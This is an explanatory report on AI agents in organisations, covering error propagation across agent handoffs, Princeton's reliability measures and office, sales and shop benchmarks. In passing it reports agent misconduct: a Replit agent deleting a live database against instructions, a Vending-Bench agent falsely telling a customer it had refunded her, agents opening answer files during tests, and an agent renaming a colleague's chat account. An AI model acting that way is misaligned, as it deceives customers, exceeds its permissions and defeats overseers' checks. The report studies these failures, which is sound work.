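# Reliability and the spread of errors in AI agents that work inside organisations

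## What AI agents do in organisations

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, pursues a task by taking actions in other software. Organisations use agents to answer customers, look up and update records, pay refunds, write reports and produce code. An agent can directly change an account balance, a booking, a file or the contents of someone's inbox, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text, which has no further effect until the user acts on it.

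Researchers and companies have not settled on one definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, set two of the best-known side by side. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stresses that the language model directs its own process and its own use of tools. A stricter test comes from Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. For them a system is an agent only if it runs a loop: the model plans a next step, acts through a tool, observes what came back, and goes round again until the task is done. ("Plans" here describes the text the model produces. It makes no claim about thought.)

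Suppose a shopper writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The model first outputs a request to look up the order, and the order system returns the date and price. The model then requests the refund policy, and after that a refund to the shopper's card. If the payment system reports that the card has expired, the model may respond by requesting store credit instead, although nobody wrote that step in advance.

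A language model only produces text, so other software, called the harness, has to act on it. The harness runs the model in a loop, carrying out the actions specified in its output and feeding the results back as new input. Each action on another system is a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the details it needs, such as an order number and an amount. Reid and colleagues use a separate term, scaffold, for the add-ons that connect the model to particular tools, memory and services. Tool calls pass through the harness, so it can hold a call until someone approves it, which makes it important for control.

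An agent also differs from a fixed automated workflow, in which programmers set the order of steps beforehand. For example, when a claim form arrives, the workflow extracts the total and pays the claim if the total is under £50. A language model may extract the total, but it does not choose the next step. In practice, much of what companies call an agent is a mix of the two. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that run what they call agents, 16 of which used structured workflows whose steps the developers had laid out. One system, which helps clinicians obtain insurers' approval for treatment, always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model decides how to carry out each step but cannot change their order.

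A handoff occurs when one agent's or person's output becomes another's input. It may be a message, a structured request from one program to another, or a shared document that one agent writes and another later reads. Handoffs through shared documents are easy to overlook, since two agents can affect each other through the same calendar or customer record even if nobody meant to connect them.

### A discount request, step by step

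*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from Microsoft and two universities, includes a simulated sales office that shows these parts working together. A customer's contract is up for renewal, with a request for an 18 per cent discount. At a meeting, one finance manager looks at the numbers and says only that they are personally inclined to support it. Approval has to come from a pricing committee, which was not at the meeting, does not know about the request and has received no application. Six agents then deal with the matter.

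| Agent | What it reads | What it writes or changes | Does it reach the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal agent | The meeting transcript | A summary of the deal | No |
| Customer-record agent | The summary | The status and note in the customer record | No |
| Forecast agent | The summary | The sales forecast | No |
| Communications agent | The results of the record and forecast steps | A draft email | Not yet |
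| Sales agent | The draft, but never the customer record | Sends the email, edits and sends it, or holds it | Yes, if it sends |
| Finance review agent | Requests for approval, if any arrive | The official decision on the discount | No |

Only the deal agent sees the transcript, so the other agents never learn what its summary leaves out. The finance review agent can rule on the discount only if a request reaches it. The customer record's status field allows four values, none of which can show that one manager likes the idea but the committee has not heard of it. The note field beside it holds 200 characters, and the system rejects anything longer. In a small example of the agent loop, the agent submits a careful note, sees that it was rejected, and has to choose what to drop.

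Ma and colleagues designed these obstacles to bring errors out, and the final email misstated the status of the discount in 38 of 150 runs. That figure is not an estimate of the error rate in real sales offices. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connect agents across business functions on purpose. When a customer-facing system did pass a query from one agent to another, it typically included the whole original context. The discount workflow is therefore harsher and somewhat more advanced than common practice.

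### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, which studies how far people can justifiably trust a technical system, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, terms that people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech. The standard definitions come from a 2004 paper by Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.

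One run of the discount workflow that Ma and colleagues traced shows a fault, an error and a failure. The summary omitted the limitation on the finance manager's support, the customer record then listed the request as reviewed, and the customer received an email stating that the company had approved the discount. The omission in the summary is the fault, the word "reviewed" in the record is the error, and the failure occurs when the email arrives. The error exists from the moment the agent writes the word, whether or not anybody looks at the record.

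Whoever designed the status field had arguably introduced a second fault before the meeting by giving the field too few values. Such a fault may cause no harm for years, until a case turns up that none of the values fits. A company that blamed only the language model would leave the faulty field in place.

An error does not always lead to a failure. If the sales agent had held the email, the record would still have been wrong, but the customer would have received nothing. Whether something counts as a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Judged alone, the deal agent has already failed when it hands over a misleading summary, and that failure is the fault that causes the next agent's error. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues describe this chain for components of any kind. It fits handoffs between agents well, since each agent starts from the previous one's output.

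### Assistance and automation

An agent can assist a person, who checks its output before it takes effect, or automate a task, so that its output takes effect without that check. Several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built agents that assist. One agent recommends repairs to computer systems for engineers to carry out, and another writes bug reports but cannot change the live system.

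The distinction between assisted and automated work applies better to single steps than to whole systems. In the simulation, a language model plays the sales agent. If a human salesperson had that role, the email would be assisted work, since someone would read it before it was sent. The record and the forecast would still be automated and would take effect as soon as the agents wrote them. A colleague in another department may therefore act on the wrong status while the draft email is still waiting for the salesperson.

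Users can also switch the same product from one mode to the other. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks its user to approve each action by default, but users can turn the approvals off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so some of them had probably moved from checking actions beforehand to watching the work as it went on. But an interruption can come too late to stop a step that takes effect at once.

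### How far deployment has gone

The available figures on AI agents count different things, and those from the consultancy McKinsey count organisations. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, which defined agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent.

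Use in any one function is much lower. Across all respondents, 12 per cent reported scaling agents in IT, 11 per cent in knowledge management, 10 per cent in software engineering and 3 per cent in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press account of the survey. Of the 1,490 respondents who answered as users of AI in their own jobs, 1,078 were executives or senior managers, who may not know how a given agent behaves in daily use. A firm that is scaling an agent may also still supervise it closely, for example by having staff check each reply even after rolling it out to every branch.

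Pan and colleagues interviewed people who build AI agents and, between July and October 2025, gathered 306 survey responses from practitioners. They kept the 86 responses that described systems in production or pilot use, though not everyone answered every question. Of the 60 who said how many steps their system takes before a person intervenes, 68 per cent said ten or fewer, and 47 per cent said fewer than five. Employees were the main users of 52 per cent of the systems, external customers of 40 per cent, and other software of the rest. Interviewees said they often deploy internally first because mistakes there do less harm and someone is nearby to catch them.

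The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks and people who attended events linked to Berkeley, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence. The sample also includes only systems that reached at least a pilot. Tight limits may have helped these projects survive, in which case abandoned ones could have looked quite different. Still, Reid and colleagues described a similar pattern in mid-2026, based on talks with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. Staff get broad agents whose work someone can review or test, while customers get narrow ones that only do jobs such as answering queries from a handbook or turning submitted documents into structured data.

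Anthropic researchers used Claude to classify 998,481 agent actions (tool calls) from business customers and developers who build on its models. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent. About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent seemed to have a human involved in some way. The 73 per cent figure is best read as an upper limit, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. However, some customers may review the work later, which Anthropic cannot observe. The data cover only one provider and include an unknown number of tests and simulations.

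Only 0.8 per cent of the calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of such an action is an email to a customer. The percentage makes the risk look smaller than it is because it counts individual calls. An agent that reads 99 records and then sends one wrong email has an irreversible share of 1 per cent. Long programming jobs lower the percentage further because they involve many repeated file edits.

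Human involvement was also lower on harder tasks. People were involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Anthropic says this is likely because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to grant more independence.

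## What reliability means for an agent

In engineering, a system's reliability is the probability that it performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Capability is what the system can do at all, and researchers usually measure it by accuracy, the share of test tasks an agent completes correctly. Two agents can have the same accuracy but differ greatly in reliability. Suppose each handles 60 per cent of refund requests correctly. The first always succeeds on some kinds of request and always fails on the rest, so the company can send the rest to its staff. The second has a 60 per cent chance of handling any given request correctly, so nobody can predict which customers will get a wrong answer.

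In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) argue that the engineering definition does not yet fit agents. That definition assumes a clear notion of failure, a known range of demands and fixed operating conditions. But an agent may pay the right refund after skipping an identity check, which one person would call a success and another a failure. It may also encounter web pages and instructions that its designers did not foresee. The researchers therefore propose measures of behaviour that can be computed now, for use until formal definitions fit agents.

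*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) keeps closer to the older standard. It argues that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence, and that changing the model, the prompt or a tool can make the evidence out of date. By that standard, a good score on the Princeton measures is evidence about one agent in one test setting, but it does not give the probability that the agent will get through a month of customer requests without a failure.

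Rabanser and colleagues studied how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other industries judge systems whose failures can kill, and drew four dimensions from them:

- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still works when the wording, the data format or the tools change.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
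- Safety, in a narrow sense, is how often it breaks set rules and how much harm results.

This definition of reliability leaves out uptime and ease of repair, which are part of the broader engineering concept of dependability, because they depend more on the servers than on the agent's behaviour.

### The Princeton experiment

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one, apart from formatting. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline while another language model plays the customer. The agent can look up, change or cancel bookings and pay refunds under a written policy. An attempt succeeds only if the airline's database ends up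 in the expected state.

The original airline set had 50 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues removed 24 in which other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, and kept the other 26. The errors had made agents look worse than they were. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8 per cent on the original set and 71.8 per cent on the cleaned one, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. Its predictability score also rose, from 0.56 to 0.78, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

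Under the published protocol, each agent attempted every task five times in identical conditions. Where the provider allowed it, the group set the model's temperature to zero to minimise randomness in how it picks words. Results still varied, because servers do not always carry out the same calculation in the same way. The group then ran the tasks again with reworded instructions, altered data formats and injected faults.

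The τ-bench scores on the group's website fit three attempts per task rather than five. For example, Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5 per cent accuracy for that OpenAI model, which equals 62 successes in 78 attempts. No whole number of successes in 130 attempts gives that figure. The task counts worked out below assume three attempts per task.

### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts at the same task end the same way. If a share p of the attempts succeed, the variance of the pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the task's score, (2p − 1)². The agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task with p = 0.9 scores 0.64, and a task with p = 0.5 scores 0.

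An agent that always fails scores 1 for outcome consistency, the same as one that always succeeds. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, comes close to always failing. It succeeded in only 20.5 per cent of its attempts, yet Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an outcome consistency of 0.761. Those two figures imply that 19 of the 26 tasks ended the same way every time, and that at least 16 of the 19 were failures. Consistent failure has some value, because testers can find it and route such requests elsewhere. But the customer still does not get the booking changed, so the consistency score means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

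A related measure, pass^k, does penalise steady failure. It is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts, so an agent that always fails scores 0. If each attempt has a 0.9 chance of success and the attempts are independent, pass^5 is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59. An agent that always solves the same nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth also has an accuracy of 90 per cent, but its average pass^5 is 0.90.

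Benchmark reports often use the more flattering pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. GPT-5.5's figures imply that it solved 23 or 24 of the 26 airline tasks at least once, but only 18 or 19 of them all three times. Pass@k is relevant when somebody can compare several attempts and keep the best, as a programmer might, but an airline customer gets only one attempt.

With so few attempts, outcome consistency is also overstated. If every attempt were a coin toss, the true score would be 0, but three tosses all match a quarter of the time, and the average observed score would be 0.33. The group chose a formula that describes the attempts it observed and does not correct for this. An earlier version understated consistency by giving every task with mixed results a zero, until readers noticed. Consistency figures from the first preprint are therefore not comparable with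 the current ones.

Two further measures concern how the agent reaches its result. Trajectory consistency compares the agent's actions across attempts, both by how often each type occurs and by their order. Across the 15 agents, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows scores of 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. The agents used much the same tools each time but in a varying order, which makes their work harder to audit. Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and the number of calls vary between attempts, and it was noticeably lower on GAIA than on τ-bench.

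Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency had improved little, and that small models often matched or beat large ones on this measure. They suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways, so its attempts vary more.

### Robustness

Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. If accuracy falls from 80 to 72 per cent when customers phrase their requests differently, the score is 0.9.

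For the rewording test, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each task the way people type, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. For the environment test, the researchers changed the names of data fields and the format of dates and times without altering their meaning. For the fault test, they made tool calls fail with a probability of 20 per cent, mostly through timeouts, server errors and request limits.

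Most models scored close to 1 on faults and changed formats. Scores on rewording varied more between models, from 0.76 to 0.96 averaged over the two benchmarks. Rewording considerably reduced several models' accuracy on GAIA, while most of the leading models coped well with it on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues think τ-bench's airline tasks leave less room for misunderstanding because only a few sequences of actions are valid. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can start the agent on a different web search.

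The results on faults are weaker evidence than the 20 per cent fault rate suggests. In the published code outline, the software that injects the faults also retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30, then 50, then 70 per cent chance of success. About one fault in ten outlasts all three retries, so only about 2 per cent of calls return a failure to the agent. An agent that makes 20 calls per attempt at a task would see at least one failure in roughly a third of its attempts. The results therefore measure recovery from occasional failures, but provide little evidence of how an agent handles a tool that stays down for hours.

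A ratio also makes weak agents look robust, because they have little accuracy to lose. Claude 3 Haiku has a robustness score of 0.979 on τ-bench, slightly above GPT-5.5's 0.973. For an agent that never succeeds, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

### Predictability

After each task, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that its work was correct. They used these self-ratings because companies that rent a leading model usually cannot inspect its internal calculations. The ratings are useful if they help a company decide which results to accept and which to send to a person.

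Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate. Of the results given about 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent should be correct. Discrimination is whether correct results get higher confidence ratings than incorrect ones. To measure it, the researchers pair every success with every failure and count how often the success has the higher rating. Random ratings would give a score of 0.5.

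An agent can be well calibrated and still fail to discriminate between its right and wrong answers. Suppose it gets 70 per cent of invoices right and rates its confidence at 70 per cent on every one. Its calibration is perfect, but the ratings don't help the accounts department choose which invoices to check. Another agent might rate its correct invoices at 95 per cent and its wrong ones at 30 per cent. It is less well calibrated, but a reviewer could find every error by checking only the invoices with low ratings.

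The Brier score combines the two qualities, and Rabanser and colleagues use it as the overall score for predictability. In their version, the score is one minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) across the tasks. The invoice agent with a constant 70 per cent confidence scores 0.79, and the one with separate ratings scores 0.97.

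Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially in the Claude family, although agents still tended to be overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. For most models on τ-bench, keeping only the most confident results gave no better accuracy than keeping a random selection. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit.

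The Brier score depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. An agent with 79.5 per cent accuracy could state 79.5 per cent confidence on every task and score 0.837. GPT-5.5, which has that accuracy on τ-bench, scored 0.844. Nearly all of its predictability score could therefore come from its accuracy and from knowing its average, even if it could not identify its own mistakes. Its separate discrimination score of 0.720 is more encouraging, but is based on only 16 failed attempts.

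### Safety

GPT-4o also judged safety by checking the record of each attempt for breaches of set rules. On τ-bench, the rules covered changes the customer had not authorised, incorrect amounts of money, skipped identity checks and exceptions to policy made under pressure from the customer. A breach counted even if it did no visible damage, as when an agent skipped the identity check but the caller turned out to be the account holder.

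The safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and only the worst violation in each attempt counts. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 5 of its 78 τ-bench attempts (6.4 per cent), with an average severity of 0.6, so its score is 1 − (0.064 × 0.6), or 0.962.

Recent models broke far fewer rules than early ones such as Claude 3 Haiku, which broke rules in 64 per cent of its attempts. Severe violations were rare. Across all the models, the most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, such as refunding more than the customer had spent.

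Rabanser and colleagues average only consistency, robustness and predictability in their overall reliability score. They leave safety out because an average hides rare disasters. An agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time and does grave harm in the remaining 1 per cent would have excellent averages. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a separate barrier to deployment.

But the safety score has the same problem, because it is also an average. An agent that causes the most serious kind of harm in 1 per cent of attempts scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor breach in 4 per cent. Severity is capped at 1, so wiping a customer database can count for at most four times as much as a minor breach. A company choosing between the two agents would have to look at the violations themselves.

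It would also need many more attempts. If an agent did grave harm once in every 100 attempts, a test of 78 attempts would miss the harm nearly half the time. Aviation regulators, by comparison, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

### How much reliability has improved

The table shows the τ-bench scores of three models. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The middle column comes from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

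| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.973 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Attempts without a violation | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Safety | 0.551 | 0.968 | 0.962 |
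| Overall reliability (without safety) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The number of tasks that ended the same way in all three attempts rose from 20 to 21 out of 26. The number of attempts without a violation fell by one, which is too small a change to be meaningful by itself.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. They tested 15 agents on two benchmarks, τ-bench for structured customer service and GAIA for open-ended research. Averaged over both, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent across the agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5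 gives it a consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, so an agent that does well in structured customer service may still behave inconsistently in open-ended research.

Some of the contrast between accuracy and reliability comes from how the overall reliability score is built. Robustness makes up a third of the score and had little room to rise, because some of the oldest models were already close to the maximum. Outcome consistency also starts high, because weak agents fail consistently. The individual measures are stronger evidence of slow progress, particularly consistency and, on GAIA, discrimination. Calibration and safety improved a great deal, so a reader who cares mainly about those two could fairly call the progress substantial.

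### Objections to the measures

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never makes a mistake would not need a separate measure of reliability, but they say current agents are far from that point. Very high accuracy does guarantee consistent outcomes. Under the formula for consistency, an agent with 99 per cent accuracy must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96, however its failures are spread. At 80 per cent accuracy, the minimum is only 0.36, so two equally accurate agents can behave very differently. High accuracy gives no such guarantee about harm, because a single failure can be a misspelt name or a deleted file.

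Others may object that variation is sometimes useful. A tool that suggests advertising slogans would be poor if it produced the same five every time, and an agent that can take several routes may get around an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. The reply is that users can drop or reweight any measure that does not suit their purpose. This is reasonable, but the overall score can then mean different things for different jobs. The division into four dimensions is also one choice among several. Lassiter and Bent, for instance, place consistency and robustness under an agent's interaction with its environment.

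Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they used only one harness for each. The harness can affect results a lot. While checking the GAIA harness, they found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers or look them up on websites that hosted copies of the test. They also found that every task involving an Excel spreadsheet failed because a software component was missing. They fixed these problems for the final version, but a different harness could still produce a different profile from the same model.

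The researchers also concede that using a language model to judge safety has reliability problems of its own, and they plan to add human checks. The scoring rules are also inconsistent. The judge's instructions place the exposure of personal data at 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale and label that range "high", but when the researchers convert scores into weights, they count the same range as medium, at 0.5. Comparisons between models still hold because the same rule applies to all of them, but the absolute safety scores could be too favourable.

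It is unclear how well the scores predict trouble in real use. Rabanser and colleagues discuss three incidents, including one in which a programming agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They argue that their tests could have exposed the weakness behind each incident before release. That is plausible, but they matched the incidents to the measures afterwards and did not run the tests on those products.

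The newest model in the results dates from May 2026, and the group had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it published them. The results therefore cannot show whether the gap between accuracy and consistency has narrowed in models released since.

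## How agents perform in tests of office and business work

Each airline task in τ-bench involves one conversation and a few changes to a single database. Office work is often broader. An employee may have to find the right file among hundreds, ask a colleague for a missing figure, fill in a spreadsheet and tell somebody it is done. Since late 2024, researchers have built tests that give agents whole tasks of this kind. In the 2026 tests that count completed tasks, the best agents complete between 44 and 84 per cent, depending on the kind of work and how strictly the test is scored.

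### Office work in a simulated company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 175 tasks in an imaginary software start-up, in areas such as programming, project management, finance, human resources and administration. The agent has a web browser, a code editor and a command line. It works in the company's code repository, shared documents, task tracker and chat system. Language models play its colleagues in the chat system, some of whom have information the agent needs.

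Each task has several checkpoints, each worth a set number of points. In one finance task, the last checkpoint requires the agent to take its questions to the right finance director. Small programs check most results by inspecting files, websites and chat logs, and a language model marks the rest. The agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. A second, more lenient score gives half its weight to the share of points earned and half to full completion.

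The best agent at launch in December 2024 completed 24 per cent of the tasks. In results added in 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3 per cent and had a lenient score of 39.3 per cent. Under the scoring formula, these figures imply that it earned about 48 per cent of all the points but only about 26 per cent of the points on the tasks it failed, so most of its failures were not near misses.

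Those models are now old, but their errors are still instructive. In one task, an agent asked a simulated colleague whom it should introduce itself to next. He named Chen Xinyi, but the agent ended the task without contacting her. Another agent could not find the right person on the chat system, so it changed a different user's name to that person's. Agents also got stuck on a welcome message they only had to close.

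Agents had the lowest success rates on data science, administration and finance tasks. They did better on software development, although many people would find that work harder. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because developers have concentrated on coding, which has plenty of public training data, while companies keep their administrative and financial documents private. They did not test human professionals on the same tasks, so it is unknown how far below 100 per cent a competent employee would score.

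Later tests have built on this design or replaced its invented tasks with real ones. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reuses the simulated company to test agents with a much larger set of tools. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns records of staff using agents at work into 852 tasks, each with fixed rules and written marking criteria. On 120 hand-audited tasks, the best combination of model and harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex, scored 0.663 out of 1. The tasks contain internal company material, so the researchers have not released them and outsiders cannot repeat the test.

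Most tests also give the agent its material instead of making it search. Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, measured how much this helps. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real firm's historical data, and two industry experts wrote eight tasks, such as a shelf-life assessment, based on events at the company. In half of the 192 runs, the agent could open everything an employee in the relevant job could see, which for some jobs meant 775 files. In the other half, it received only the files one of the experts had picked, typically nine.

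The agents met 76.7 per cent of the marking criteria with the hand-picked files and 68.0 per cent with all the files. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only eight tasks (95 per cent interval 1.0 to 15.6 percentage points), but the cause is clearer. When agents found the evidence they needed, they did about equally well in both conditions (82.7 and 84.2 per cent), but they found it less often with all the files. The best agent under these conditions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, met 79.5 per cent of the criteria.

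In research and report-writing, a common error is for the agent to write the document without reading the file that settles the question. A manager may find this hard to notice because the finished text can look the same either way.

### Sales and customer service

Salesforce, which sells software for keeping customer records, has published two tests of this work. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 kinds of task, including sending a customer's case to the right team, drawing lessons from sales calls and spotting invalid product combinations in a quote. The agent can search the records with two query tools and reply to the user, but it cannot change anything. Answers such as record numbers must match the correct answer exactly, while written answers are scored by how many words they share with it.

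Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded less often when it had to ask for details than when the request contained everything it needed. Its success rate fell from 58.3 to 30.0 per cent at a simulated company selling to consumers, and from 54.1 to 35.1 per cent at one selling to other businesses. The headline result for leading agents, a fall from about 58 to 35 per cent, takes its first figure from the consumer company and its second from the other. In nine of the 20 failed conversations that were reviewed, the agent had not obtained all the information it needed. It did much better at following a set procedure, with at least 83 per cent success when it had the full request, than at answering questions from long texts, where it never passed 37 per cent.

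Huang and colleagues also tested confidentiality by asking the agents for other customers' personal details, internal sales figures and unpublished company rules, all of which the agents should have refused to give. With ordinary instructions, no model refused more than 3 per cent of the time. When explicitly told to decline such requests, GPT-4o mini refused 62.9 per cent of the single-message requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 24.2 per cent. Most models refused less often in longer conversations.

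An agent that did not refuse a request may still have disclosed nothing, because it may have searched and found nothing. The requests for internal figures also resemble tasks that earn marks elsewhere in the same test, so an agent without explicit instructions may have had little reason to treat them differently. Even so, a company should not expect an agent to protect confidential data just because a human employee would.

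The researchers concluded that better confidentiality made agents worse at other work, but the effect varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8 to 33.1 per cent. GPT-4o mini did no worse on the single-message tasks, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick improved slightly, though it hardly refused more often.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a newer test from Salesforce, lets agents change records. It has 555 tasks in nine areas, including retail, travel, payments and customer support. The agent must pass every check set for a task. Depending on the task, these cover which actions the agent took, with what details and in what order; what it told the customer; how the records ended up; and whether it avoided the records or actions it had to leave alone.

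Success rates across 16 models ranged from 64.3 to 83.6 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest. Eight models scored within three percentage points of one another. These scores cannot be compared with those from CRMArena-Pro to measure a year's progress, because the tasks, tools and scoring differ.

In one failed run, which involved a $15.50 purchase, the agent gave an acceptable reply and took the required actions in the right order, but it put the checkout through twice. The customer's loyalty balance came to 310 points instead of 155, and only the check on the final records caught the error. For the four models that Banerjee and colleagues examined in this way, marking the reply alone would have overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points, because in roughly one task in ten the reply passed but the agent had got something else wrong.

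Skipped or incorrect actions were the largest category of failure for every model, and policy breaches were less common. On the 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, agents broke a prohibition in 8.8 per cent of attempts. In another 24.4 per cent, they obeyed every prohibition but still failed to do the task properly. Obeying the prohibitions means little by itself, because an agent that does nothing also obeys them.

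Customer support was the hardest area, with an average success rate of 56.4 per cent. The best model in this area, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, reached 68.0 per cent but ranked only twelfth overall, so the overall ranking could mislead a company choosing an agent for its support desk. Consistency also remained a problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5 per cent over three rounds but completed only 78.2 per cent of the tasks all three times (its pass^3 score).

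### Freelance and professional projects

Some tests require agents to produce finished work that a client would pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. The agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

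When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on six of the 240 projects (2.5 per cent). Common faults were damaged files, missing parts and poor workmanship. This baseline predates every model released in 2026, so it does not describe current agents.

More recent scores, from other tests of professional work, are higher. In APEX-Agents, experts set up a project with files and tools, then write tasks for an agent to do in it. Mercor, which runs the test, reports in *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* that Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 43.5 per cent of tasks at the first attempt. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 long tasks from 55 branches of industry, of which Gemini 4 Carbon, the top scorer, passed 45.9 per cent. The outcomes of these tasks are easier to verify than the quality of a film or a building design, so the higher scores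 do not mean that agents have improved nearly twentyfold at freelance work.

### Running a shop

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, introduced a simulated vending-machine business in *Vending-Bench* (2025). The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It orders stock from suppliers by email, sets prices and collects the cash, and its score is what the business is worth at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, but the model's worst run finished below $500. Agents sometimes treated goods as delivered before they had arrived, then failed to recover when they could not stock them.

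A second version of the test lasts a simulated year. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with an average balance of about $8,000. In one run, the agent told a customer that it had refunded her for an expired chocolate bar, but it never sent the money. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, so this was not an ordinary mistake. The run shows that an agent can score well on profit while making false statements to customers.

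In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs also had an agent run a real shop, a small fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices, message customers and email Andon Labs, whose staff did the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

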